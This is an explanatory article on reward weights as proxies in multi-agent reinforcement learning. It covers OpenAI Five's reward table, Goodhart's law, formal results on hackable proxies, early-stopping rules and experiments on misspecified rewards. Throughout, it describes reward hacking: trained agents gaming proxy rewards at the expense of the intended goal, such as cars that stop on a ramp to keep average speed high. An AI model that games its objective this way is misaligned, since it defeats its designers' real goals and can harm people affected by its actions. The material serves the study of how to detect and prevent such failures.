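# Reward weights as proxies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how they fail, and how failures are detected and corrected

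## What are reward weights, and why do they only stand in for the goal?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its uses include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, automated trading and competitive video games. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each agent a number after every step, rather than programming the agents' behaviour directly. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agents towards whatever behaviour collects more reward.

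All but the simplest reward functions usually add up several measured quantities, each multiplied by a reward weight, a number the designer chooses to set that quantity's importance. The designer's intended objective, such as safe and fluent traffic, a well-run warehouse or a won match, rarely has the form of a weighted sum. The weighted sum is therefore a proxy reward, which the agents train on in place of the intended objective.

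### Several agents in one environment

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of environment states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, each agent observes the state and picks an action. The current state and the combination of all the agents' actions, called the joint action, determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then receives its own reward. The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier events. A more general version covers agents that see only part of the state, as drivers and card players do.

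An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and a joint policy is one such rule per agent. The return is the sum of the rewards that an agent collects over an episode, which is one complete run such as a single match. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

return of agent i = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

Here r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

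With a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With several agents, this definition no longer works because each agent's return also depends on what the others do. The most common replacement is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. Such a policy is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −3. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting gives a higher return whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would be better off if both cooperated.

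Social welfare, the sum of all agents' returns, falls from −2 under mutual cooperation to −6 in equilibrium, the lowest total in the game. A designer who gives each agent its own reward and trains each one well can get this kind of result.

One solution is a team reward, which every agent receives in full or in equal shares. Whatever raises one agent's return then raises everyone's, but the learning signal is weaker. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with three robots that gather items on a grid. All three try to collect an item and receive +1, but one of them was too weak to contribute. The reward does not distinguish its useless action from the useful ones. Working out whose action earned the reward is the problem of multi-agent credit assignment, and it is a major reason designers do not use team rewards everywhere.

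### The reward as a weighted sum

Suppose that a designer measures K quantities, the reward terms, for each agent. Writing f_k(i) for the value of term k for agent i, and w_k for its weight, the agent's individual reward at one step is

ρ_i = w_1·f_1(i) + w_2·f_2(i) + … + w_K·f_K(i)

Autonomous driving has a typical list of reward terms. Albrecht and colleagues describe a version with a large penalty for collisions, smaller penalties for abrupt braking and frequent lane changes, and a reward for short driving times. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio determines how much of one outcome offsets another. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for a minute of delay, a policy that causes one more collision but saves 1,001 minutes scores higher. Few designers would endorse that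 trade if asked directly, but they have to choose some number.

A separate decision concerns weights across agents. The reward that agent i trains on can include the individual rewards of the others:

r_i = c_i1·ρ_1 + c_i2·ρ_2 + … + c_in·ρ_n

If agent i's own coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, the agent is rewarded only for its own results. If all coefficients are equal, the agents share a team reward. In a warehouse, for example, the designer can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all the robots whenever any of them completes one. The incentives are very different, even though both schemes reward completed orders with the same weight.

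Both sets of weights can also change during training. A designer may reward basic skills at first and results later, or start with self-interested agents and make them share more of their rewards as they improve. Several reward functions then shape the final policies.

### OpenAI Five as a worked case

OpenAI Five is a well-documented example in which the designers made all of these decisions at once. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes on its team. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

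In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) state an unusually clear objective, a policy with the highest possible probability of beating professional players. But a game lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions per hero, and a single signal at the end gives little guidance about which decisions were good. So they trained on a different reward, which also counted events that human players generally regard as good, such as gaining resources. They drew up the list of events once, at the start of the project, based on the team's familiarity with the game. They later made minor adjustments and judged that the first choice had worked fairly well.

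A selection from their table shows the result:

| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
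| Last hit (the blow that finishes off a unit) | −0.16 | The hero that struck it |

Some of these weights are absurd if taken at face value. Destroying a barracks earns a larger reward than winning the game, and killing an enemy hero, which every player tries to do, carries a penalty.

The negative weights offset part of the reward that other terms give for the same event. A last hit also brings gold and experience, which have their own weights in the table. Berner and colleagues considered the combined reward too high, so they subtracted 0.16 to bring the total for a last hit down to about 0.4. The gold and experience must therefore have been worth about 0.56. The −0.6 for a kill is the same kind of correction. Because the terms overlap in this way, no weight in the table has a meaning by itself. If a designer halved the weights on gold and experience but left the −0.16 alone, the total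 for a last hit would fall from about 0.4 to 0.12, a cut of 70%.

Only one team can win, so the designers also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. A hero's death, at −1, gave every hero on the opposing team 0.2. Heroes grow stronger as a game goes on, which would have made late-game rewards dominate the total. To correct for this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. After 30 minutes the factor is about 0.22, which reduces the barracks reward from 6 to about 1.3.

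Discounting, by contrast, reduced the influence of a distant win. Berner and colleagues express the discount as a time horizon, which was 180 seconds in their smaller comparison experiments. At that horizon, a win 30 minutes away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its nominal value. For most of a game, then, the agents in those experiments were learning almost entirely from the intermediate terms, even though victory had one of the largest weights in the table. The behavior a reward function encourages therefore depends on the discount as well as the weights.

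### Team spirit

For the weights across agents, the designers used a single number, which they named team spirit and wrote τ. If ρ_i is a hero's individual reward and mean(ρ) is the average over the five heroes on its team, the hero trains on

r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ)

Suppose that one hero gains 100 gold early in the game, worth 0.6, while its four teammates earn nothing. Leaving aside the other adjustments, the payments are:

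| Team spirit τ | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate | Fraction the hero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the self-interest share, s, the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps, with the rest going to the others. For a team of five, s equals 1 − 0.8τ.

The five rewards add up to 0.6 in every row. For any given course of events, team spirit changes only how the team's total reward is divided, but that is enough to change behaviour. For example, a hero might sacrifice itself, losing 1 in reward, so that a teammate gains 300 gold, worth 1.8. The team gains 0.8 in total, whatever the value of τ. The hero loses 1 at τ = 0, loses 0.42 at τ = 0.5, and gains 0.16 at τ = 1. The sacrifice benefits the hero only when τ exceeds about 0.86.

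Changing how much heroes share rewards also changes the effective weights of the terms relative to each other, even though the weights in the table stay the same. Every hero receives 5 for a win, whatever the value of τ, but the value to a hero of its own gold falls by a factor of five as τ goes from 0 to 1. A win is therefore nominally worth about 830 units of the hero's own gold when τ is 0 and about 4,200 when τ is 1.

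Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately cared about τ = 1, because they wanted the whole team to succeed. They nevertheless started training at 0.3 and raised τ to 1.0 over the course of the project, because a hero that receives a fifth of everything its teammates earn gets a noisy signal about its own actions (the credit-assignment problem). In a comparison limited to early training, agents with τ = 0 improved fastest at the very beginning, and agents with τ = 0.5 did best once they had reached a moderate level. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later on, but the experiment did not run long enough to test this. They also lengthened the time horizon during training, from 60 seconds to 840, which gradually gave distant events such as victory more influence.

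### What happened without the intermediate rewards

The intermediate terms in the table are mostly shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, not because they value the events themselves. Berner and colleagues loosely based their reward on a theory of how to add such terms without changing which policies are best, but stated that the theory's guarantees did not apply to their case. The policy with the highest shaped reward was therefore not guaranteed to be the one most likely to win.

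They ran one small experiment on the question, in which they removed all the intermediate rewards and trained agents on winning and losing alone. They extended the time horizon to an hour so that the final result could influence early decisions. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game outcomes. On their scale, an agent that plays at random scores 0, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. An agent rated ten points above its opponent wins about 85% of games.

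The agents trained only on the result scored 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs. The designers called this surprising. The agents played less effectively at the beginning of games but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end, and they needed far more experience than agents trained on the full reward.

So the intermediate rewards were not strictly necessary for competent play, and at this scale they mainly made training faster. The experiment is limited as evidence about weights because it changed the time horizon along with the reward and removed every intermediate term at once. It cannot show, for example, whether −0.6 for a kill was better than −0.3. It also stopped far below championship level, so whether the table helped or held back the strongest agents remains unknown.

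A smaller example is more typical of how designers set weights. At one stage the agents began moving as a group of five in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases. This raised their reward in the short term but lowered it in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent outside its assigned lane. When they later trained agents without this penalty, they found that it had made little difference.

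### Goodhart's law, and what "proxy" means here

The worry about stand-in measures is older than reinforcement learning. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

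At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

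In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law doesn't indicate when the relationship between a measure and a goal will collapse, or how badly. Later work was more precise and formally defined reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the intended objective. But the mechanism Goodhart had in mind still applies to reward weights. People who face a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the old relationship between the measure and the goal held only under the old behaviour.

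Gold in Dota 2 plays the role of money in that story. In games between humans, teams that gather more gold tend to win, since gold buys equipment. The weight of 0.006 turns this tendency into a fixed reward for each unit of gold, even when more gold would not help. The agents also kept the reward for gold they later lost. Training then searches for policies that score well on this reward, and it can find ways of playing in which gold and winning no longer go together.

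A reward weight is a proxy because it estimates in advance how much an event usually contributes to something else the designer wants. The designer does not value the event for its own sake, or not at exactly that rate. These estimates can be good enough, as they were for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2. Every game of Dota 2 ends in a win or a loss, so OpenAI Five's designers could also rate their agents by results rather than by the reward they collected. Many designers lack such a score. In a traffic system or a warehouse, the weighted sum may be the only measure of success available.

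## Why can optimising a weighted proxy harder make the real outcome worse?

Suppose that a designer trains a warehouse robot on two reward terms: orders delivered, and a safety score that near misses can push below zero. The designer cares about the two equally, so the true weights are (1, 1), but gives safety a weight of only 0.2 in the proxy. The robot can learn three policies, with these totals per episode:

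| Policy | Deliveries, safety | True value, weights (1, 1) | Proxy reward, weights (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7, 4 | 11 | 7.8 |
| C | 10, −2 | 8 | 9.6 |

Optimisation pressure is how thoroughly training searches for high proxy reward. Larger neural networks and longer training both increase it. Suppose a short run finds only policy A, a longer one also finds B, and the longest finds all three. The robot keeps the policy with the highest proxy reward it has found, so its proxy reward rises from 6 to 7.8 to 9.6. The true value rises from 10 to 11 and then falls to 8, but a designer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

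Moving from A to B gives up 1 point of safety for 2 more deliveries, which increases the total reward under either set of weights. Moving from B to C gives up 6 points of safety for 3 more deliveries. This lowers the true reward by 3, but the proxy reward rises by 1.8 because the lost safety reduces it by only 1.2. The error in the weight was the same for both moves, but it did no harm until the search reached a policy that gave up a lot of safety.

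### When a wrong weight does no harm

If the weight on safety is w and the weight on deliveries stays at 1, policy A scores 5 + 5w, B scores 7 + 4w, and C scores 10 − 2w. B beats A when w is below 2 and beats C when w is above 0.5, so a full search selects B, the best policy, for any weight between 0.5 and 2. A designer who picks 0.6 has the weight badly wrong but still gets the right behaviour. At 0.49, the robot switches to C, and the true value drops straight from 11 to 8. Setting the weight too high does less harm here, because a weight above 2 leads to A, which loses only 1.

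The sharp threshold comes from having only three policies. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with a continuous range of options, in which two equally valuable quantities x and y share a budget, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best choice is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If a designer gives y a weight below 1 and maximises the weighted sum, the total falls gradually as that weight decreases. A weight of 0.9 lowers the total by less than 0.01, a weight of 0.2 brings it down to 5.80, and a weight of zero, the case Neth considers, brings it down to 4.25. Whether the loss is sudden or gradual depends on which policies are possible, and designers seldom know that before training.

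If only one weight is wrong, the true value lost by choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward instead of the truly best one equals the error in the weight times the amount of that term given up, minus the gain in proxy reward. For B and C this is 0.8 × 6 − 1.8 = 3. The loss can't exceed the error times the term's full range, which here is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. Small errors therefore matter most on terms that can fall a long way.

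### What a safe proxy would have to satisfy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that is safe to optimise. They call the intended objective the true reward, and they compare the expected returns, J, of pairs of policies. A proxy is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

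J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Two policies may still score equally on one reward and differently on the other. Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little interest: a constant reward, which ranks no policy above another, and what Skalse and colleagues call an equivalent reward, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

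This is a stricter test than picking the best policy. At w = 0.6, the robot's proxy scores are 8 for A, 9.4 for B and 8.8 for C. A full search finds B, but a search that missed B would choose C over A, even though C is worse. The proxy is unhackable on these three policies only if w lies between about 0.71 and 2.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designer simplifies by weighting them equally. This proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are truly worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal weights fail, because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, though they are worth only 2.5. Rounding off weights is safe as long as the differences it ignores never add up to more than a difference the proxy counts.

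Most learning algorithms also consider stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with certain probabilities, and almost no proxy is unhackable once these are included. For example, w = 0.9 is unhackable when the only policies are A, B and C. But if the robot chooses at random at the start of each episode, following B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, it averages 8.2 deliveries and a safety score of 1.6. This mixture's true reward is 9.8, below A's 10, but its proxy reward is 9.64, above A's 9.5. For every weight except 1, some mixture produces a reversal like this.

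Skalse and colleagues proved the general result for a single agent in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies includes every small adjustment to the action probabilities of at least one policy, then a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. So if two terms of a weighted reward can vary independently, any error in the ratio of their weights makes the proxy hackable.

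*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more intuitive proof of the same theorem. If a small change to a policy raises its proxy return and lowers its true return, then the proxy misranks the policies before and after the change. No such change exists only if the two returns rise fastest in the same direction at every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

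### Restricting the set of policies

Designers can't avoid this problem by assuming that a competent learner won't end up with a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds if the set contains only policies within a small margin of the best achievable return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, whatever the true reward is. In the warehouse, w = 5/7 gives such a proxy, because its only change to the true ranking is to tie A and C. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* made a small correction to the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each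 state. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so two non-constant rewards must either agree on every pair of policies or disagree on every pair.

The guarantee is only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding that proxy requires knowledge of the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later reduces the list to the minimum of two policies, the optimal one for the current proxy and a reference policy. Unhackability then means only that the proxy and the true reward do not rank those two in opposite orders.

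Nearly every proxy is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, but they call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats a reversal between policies that score 9.8 and 10 the same as a disaster. It also counts policies that training is unlikely to find because they score badly on the proxy, even though they do very well on the true reward, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy can be hacked in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training will do it.

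*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the definition for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the simulator is wrong. It counts a reversal only if one policy beats another by more than a tolerance ε in the simulator and loses to it by more than ε in reality. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. No such reversal can then occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is shorter than √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the limit is 100 steps. Designers train many robots and vehicles in simulation, where policies can be misranked even if the reward weights are correct.

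### The geometry of the turning point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why the true return often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

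A policy's return is the sum of each of its visit counts times the matching reward. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, a reward function is a direction, and policies further in that direction earn more. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ, after removing any part of the rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies alike, and at 180° they rank them in reverse.

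Training moves the policy through the polytope, roughly in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90° and training starts in the interior, the true return must rise at first. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and turns to follow it. The proxy reward still increases, but the new direction may lower the true return. Each further face forces another turn. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, which makes a harmful turn more likely later in training.

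The warehouse example is a two-dimensional version of the same picture, with deliveries on one axis and safety on the other. The directions of the true weights (1, 1) and the proxy weights (1, 0.2) are 34° apart. From A to B, the proxy gains 0.80 per unit of distance and the true value also rises. The path turns at B, and from there to C the proxy gains only 0.27 per unit while the true value falls.

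To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small single-agent environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments of up to 512 states, and branching trees. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

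That figure depends on how the rewards were sampled, and designers don't choose weights by blending in random numbers. It also counts drops of any size and leaves out proxies that led to a mediocre policy without a drop. It is good evidence that the effect can arise without a specially constructed example, but only weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

The polytope describes one decision-maker, and it would also describe a team controlled by a single central policy. But if each agent randomises independently, the team cannot reach some of the points in the polytope. For example, two robots that each toss their own coin cannot reliably both go left half the time and both go right the other half.

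### Stopping early, and what it costs

If a designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Training should stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Past that point, at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would start to fall, and it could be the true one.

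In the warehouse, sin(34°) times the length of the vector (1, 0.2) is about 0.57. The step from A to B gains 0.80 per unit, which is more than 0.57, so training continues. The step to C would gain only 0.27, so training stops at B, the best policy. The designer didn't need to know the direction in which the weights were off, only how far off they might be.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents the fall, and in their experiments it did so every time. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the rule stops when any reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. Suppose that safety in the warehouse should have had a weight of 0.3. C would then be worth 9.4 and B only 8.2, but a designer who allowed for an error of 34° would still stop at B. If the assumed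 limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires estimates of the visit counts, which are noisy and resource-intensive in large environments.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a different argument for limiting optimisation, based on how much information a proxy must carry about the true reward for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. Under their assumptions, the amount is impractically large, and an agent with less does worse than one that acts with no information. They also prove that, for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy that does better than acting with no information if it is optimised weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

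The first result assumes that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption fails completely when the proxy is a weighted sum with the right terms and only the weights are uncertain, because a few numbers then determine the value of every outcome. The result is therefore more relevant to proxies that leave out much of what the designer cares about. Marklund and colleagues also note that most documented reward hacking has been benign, and that designers could usually fix it by changing the objective.

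### Four ways for a weight to go wrong

The turning point in the geometric account is one way a proxy can diverge from a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways, and someone setting weights needs to respond to each differently.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a warehouse gives every order a weight of 1, although some orders matter more, the policy that handles the most orders will probably have handled a disproportionate share of trivial ones. That policy is likely to be good, but less good than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores in proportion to the known error.

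In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes behaviour out of the range in which the measure was reliable. A designer of self-driving cars might set the weight on speed based on ordinary city traffic, where driving a few kilometres per hour faster saves time at little risk. A policy that drives at twice the usual speed still earns the same reward for each extra kilometre per hour, even though the risk is much greater. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because the change can be abrupt and does not show up in data from normal driving.

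Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated because of a third factor, which training on the proxy doesn't change. Attentive drivers brake gently and have few accidents, but it is their attention that prevents the accidents. A heavy penalty on abrupt braking can therefore produce a car that brakes gently when it should brake hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem in language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a learned reward may come to favour length, and optimising it then produces longer answers that are no better.

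In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy. Suppose a trading program earns reward for buying when many buy orders are waiting, because prices have tended to rise afterwards. A rival who discovers this can place buy orders and then withdraw them, so that the signal stops predicting prices. No weight chosen from past data would have allowed for the rival's response.

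*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional variant is hardly what Goodhart's original remark was about. The second objection has some force for reward weights, because regressional error by itself makes a policy disappointing, whereas the other three variants can make further training harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the four also overlap in practice.

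### Why the tail of the error matters

A mathematical model can distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps less than hoped from cases where it does harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the goal plus an error. They imagine drawing many candidate policies at random and keeping the top fraction by proxy score, then ask how the average value of the goal among the policies kept changes as that fraction shrinks. They first assume that the error is independent of the goal.

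Whether stricter selection on the proxy harms the goal depends on how quickly very large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the goal improves and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the error follows a power law, under which enormous values are uncommon but not negligible, and the goal improves and then falls back to what a random choice would have given.

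A policy can get a very high proxy score because it is very good or because the proxy's error is very large. A very high score most likely comes from a good policy and a moderate error if the error is thin-tailed, but from an ordinary policy and a huge error if it is thick-tailed. If the goal's value is also thick-tailed, which explanation is more likely depends on which tail is thicker.

A high correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection when the error has thick tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also construct a worst case, in which the error depends on the goal and has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Increasingly strict selection then lowers the goal without limit, even though the error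 averages zero at every level of the goal.

The error in a misweighted proxy is the error in the weight times the total for that term. In the warehouse example, this comes to −4 for A, −3.2 for B and +1.6 for C. The tail of the error is therefore the tail of the misweighted term. A trading loss or the length of a queue can have a thick tail, but the fraction of orders that arrive late cannot, because it stays between 0 and 1. By this reasoning, a designer should take most care over the weights on quantities that have no natural limit.

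It also means that we cannot assume the error and the goal are independent, since the same term enters both. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the case they call benign, the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Stricter selection on the proxy then improves the goal without limit, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero.

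Under their formula with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0.2), each extra point of proxy reward would add about 1.15 points of true value if deliveries and safety were independent and normally distributed across candidate policies, with equal spread. The fivefold error in the weight would then do no harm. It does harm in the table because the only way to get from 7 deliveries to 10 is to give up 6 points of safety.

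Majka and El-Mhamdi also found a case in which thin tails are worse. They linked an exponentially distributed goal to a power-law error so that large errors tended to accompany low values of the goal. Strict selection then drove the goal to its minimum, and the goal fell faster when the error had a thinner tail. The thickness of the tail is therefore an unreliable guide unless we know how the error and the goal are related. The case of a thick-tailed goal that depends on the error remains unsolved.

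Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make the real outcome worse, because the tail of the error depends on the true goal, which the designer could not write down. They therefore argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for narrower systems, where a designer who can measure results directly, as OpenAI Five's designers could, can look for the turning point during training. Maier and colleagues also note that training never fully optimises its objective, because data and networks are finite and search is imperfect. Theorems about perfect maximisers therefore describe an extreme that real agents approach to differing degrees.

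### Is there a true reward to fall short of?

All of this theory compares the proxy with a true reward, but a designer may not have one, because people's preferences are often inconsistent. If no correct weight exists, it is unclear what it means to call a weight of 0.2 wrong.

Neth examines which assumptions are needed to show that optimising a proxy eventually causes harm, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the proxy omits some of the things that matter, and complete optimisation drives all the omitted things to their lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm assumes that numerical differences in true utility are meaningful, and it excludes any utility with a lower bound. Neth proposes a weaker condition, that something the proxy omits is above its minimum today and that any world with that thing at its minimum would be worse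 than today's. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, and the ranking can leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared. The weaker condition is enough to show that optimisation eventually leaves things worse than they were, but not how soon.

Neth notes that proxies with the wrong weights are a separate kind, which the model does not cover. The objection applies to them even more strongly. As long as every term that matters has a positive weight, no available policy can match the policy that scores highest on the proxy on every term and beat it on one. Policy C has the worst safety score of the three but makes the most deliveries, so whether it is a failure depends entirely on how much safety each delivery is worth. The angles of Karwowski and colleagues and the correlations of El-Mhamdi and Hoang both take that exchange rate as given.

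The designer can often manage with less. To reject C in favour of B, the designer only needs to judge that 3 more deliveries do not make up for the loss of 6 points of safety. A person can compare these two concrete outcomes without first choosing a weight for safety, and preferring B implies that the true weight is above 0.5.

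## How much harm do wrong weights do, compared with wrong terms?

In the warehouse example, the reward had the right terms, and setting the safety weight too low did no harm until it fell below 0.5. A reward function can also contain a term that measures the wrong thing or omit something that matters, and changing the weights on the existing terms may not fix either problem. Designers have limited time to check a reward, so it helps to know which mistakes tend to do more harm.

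In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared wrong weights with wrong terms in four simulators: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. They chose a true reward for each simulator and built nine faulty proxies in total. They then trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true reward.

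Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types. A misweighting has the right terms in the wrong proportions, such as a traffic reward that counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too little. An ontological misspecification uses the wrong measure for the right concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A scope misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area, such as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways, which may push congestion onto local streets.

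### Nine faulty rewards

To raise the optimisation pressure, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Their results were:

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
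| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Wrong measure | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political costs | Wrong measure | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
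| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Wrong measure | No |
| Insulin | Minimises health risk, not expected cost | Wrong measure | Yes |

As networks grew, the true reward fell under only one of the four misweightings, but under three of the four wrong measures and the single scope error.

The average-speed proxy shows how a wrong measure fails. Cars join a highway from a ramp, and the learned policy controls some of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

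Suppose ten cars on the highway are travelling at 30 metres per second. If they all slow to 27 so that an eleventh can join at that speed, the average speed is 27. If the eleventh car stops on the ramp instead, the other ten keep their speed and the average is 27.3. Over the next 2,700 metres, every car takes 100 seconds with the merge. Without it, ten cars take 90 seconds, and the average journey is longer than with the merge if the stopped car takes more than 200 seconds. A longer wait adds to the stopped car's journey time but can't lower its speed below zero.

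In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. In Riverraid, by contrast, the penalty for shooting worked even though it was the wrong measure. The true reward was the game score, and agents that avoided shooting survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

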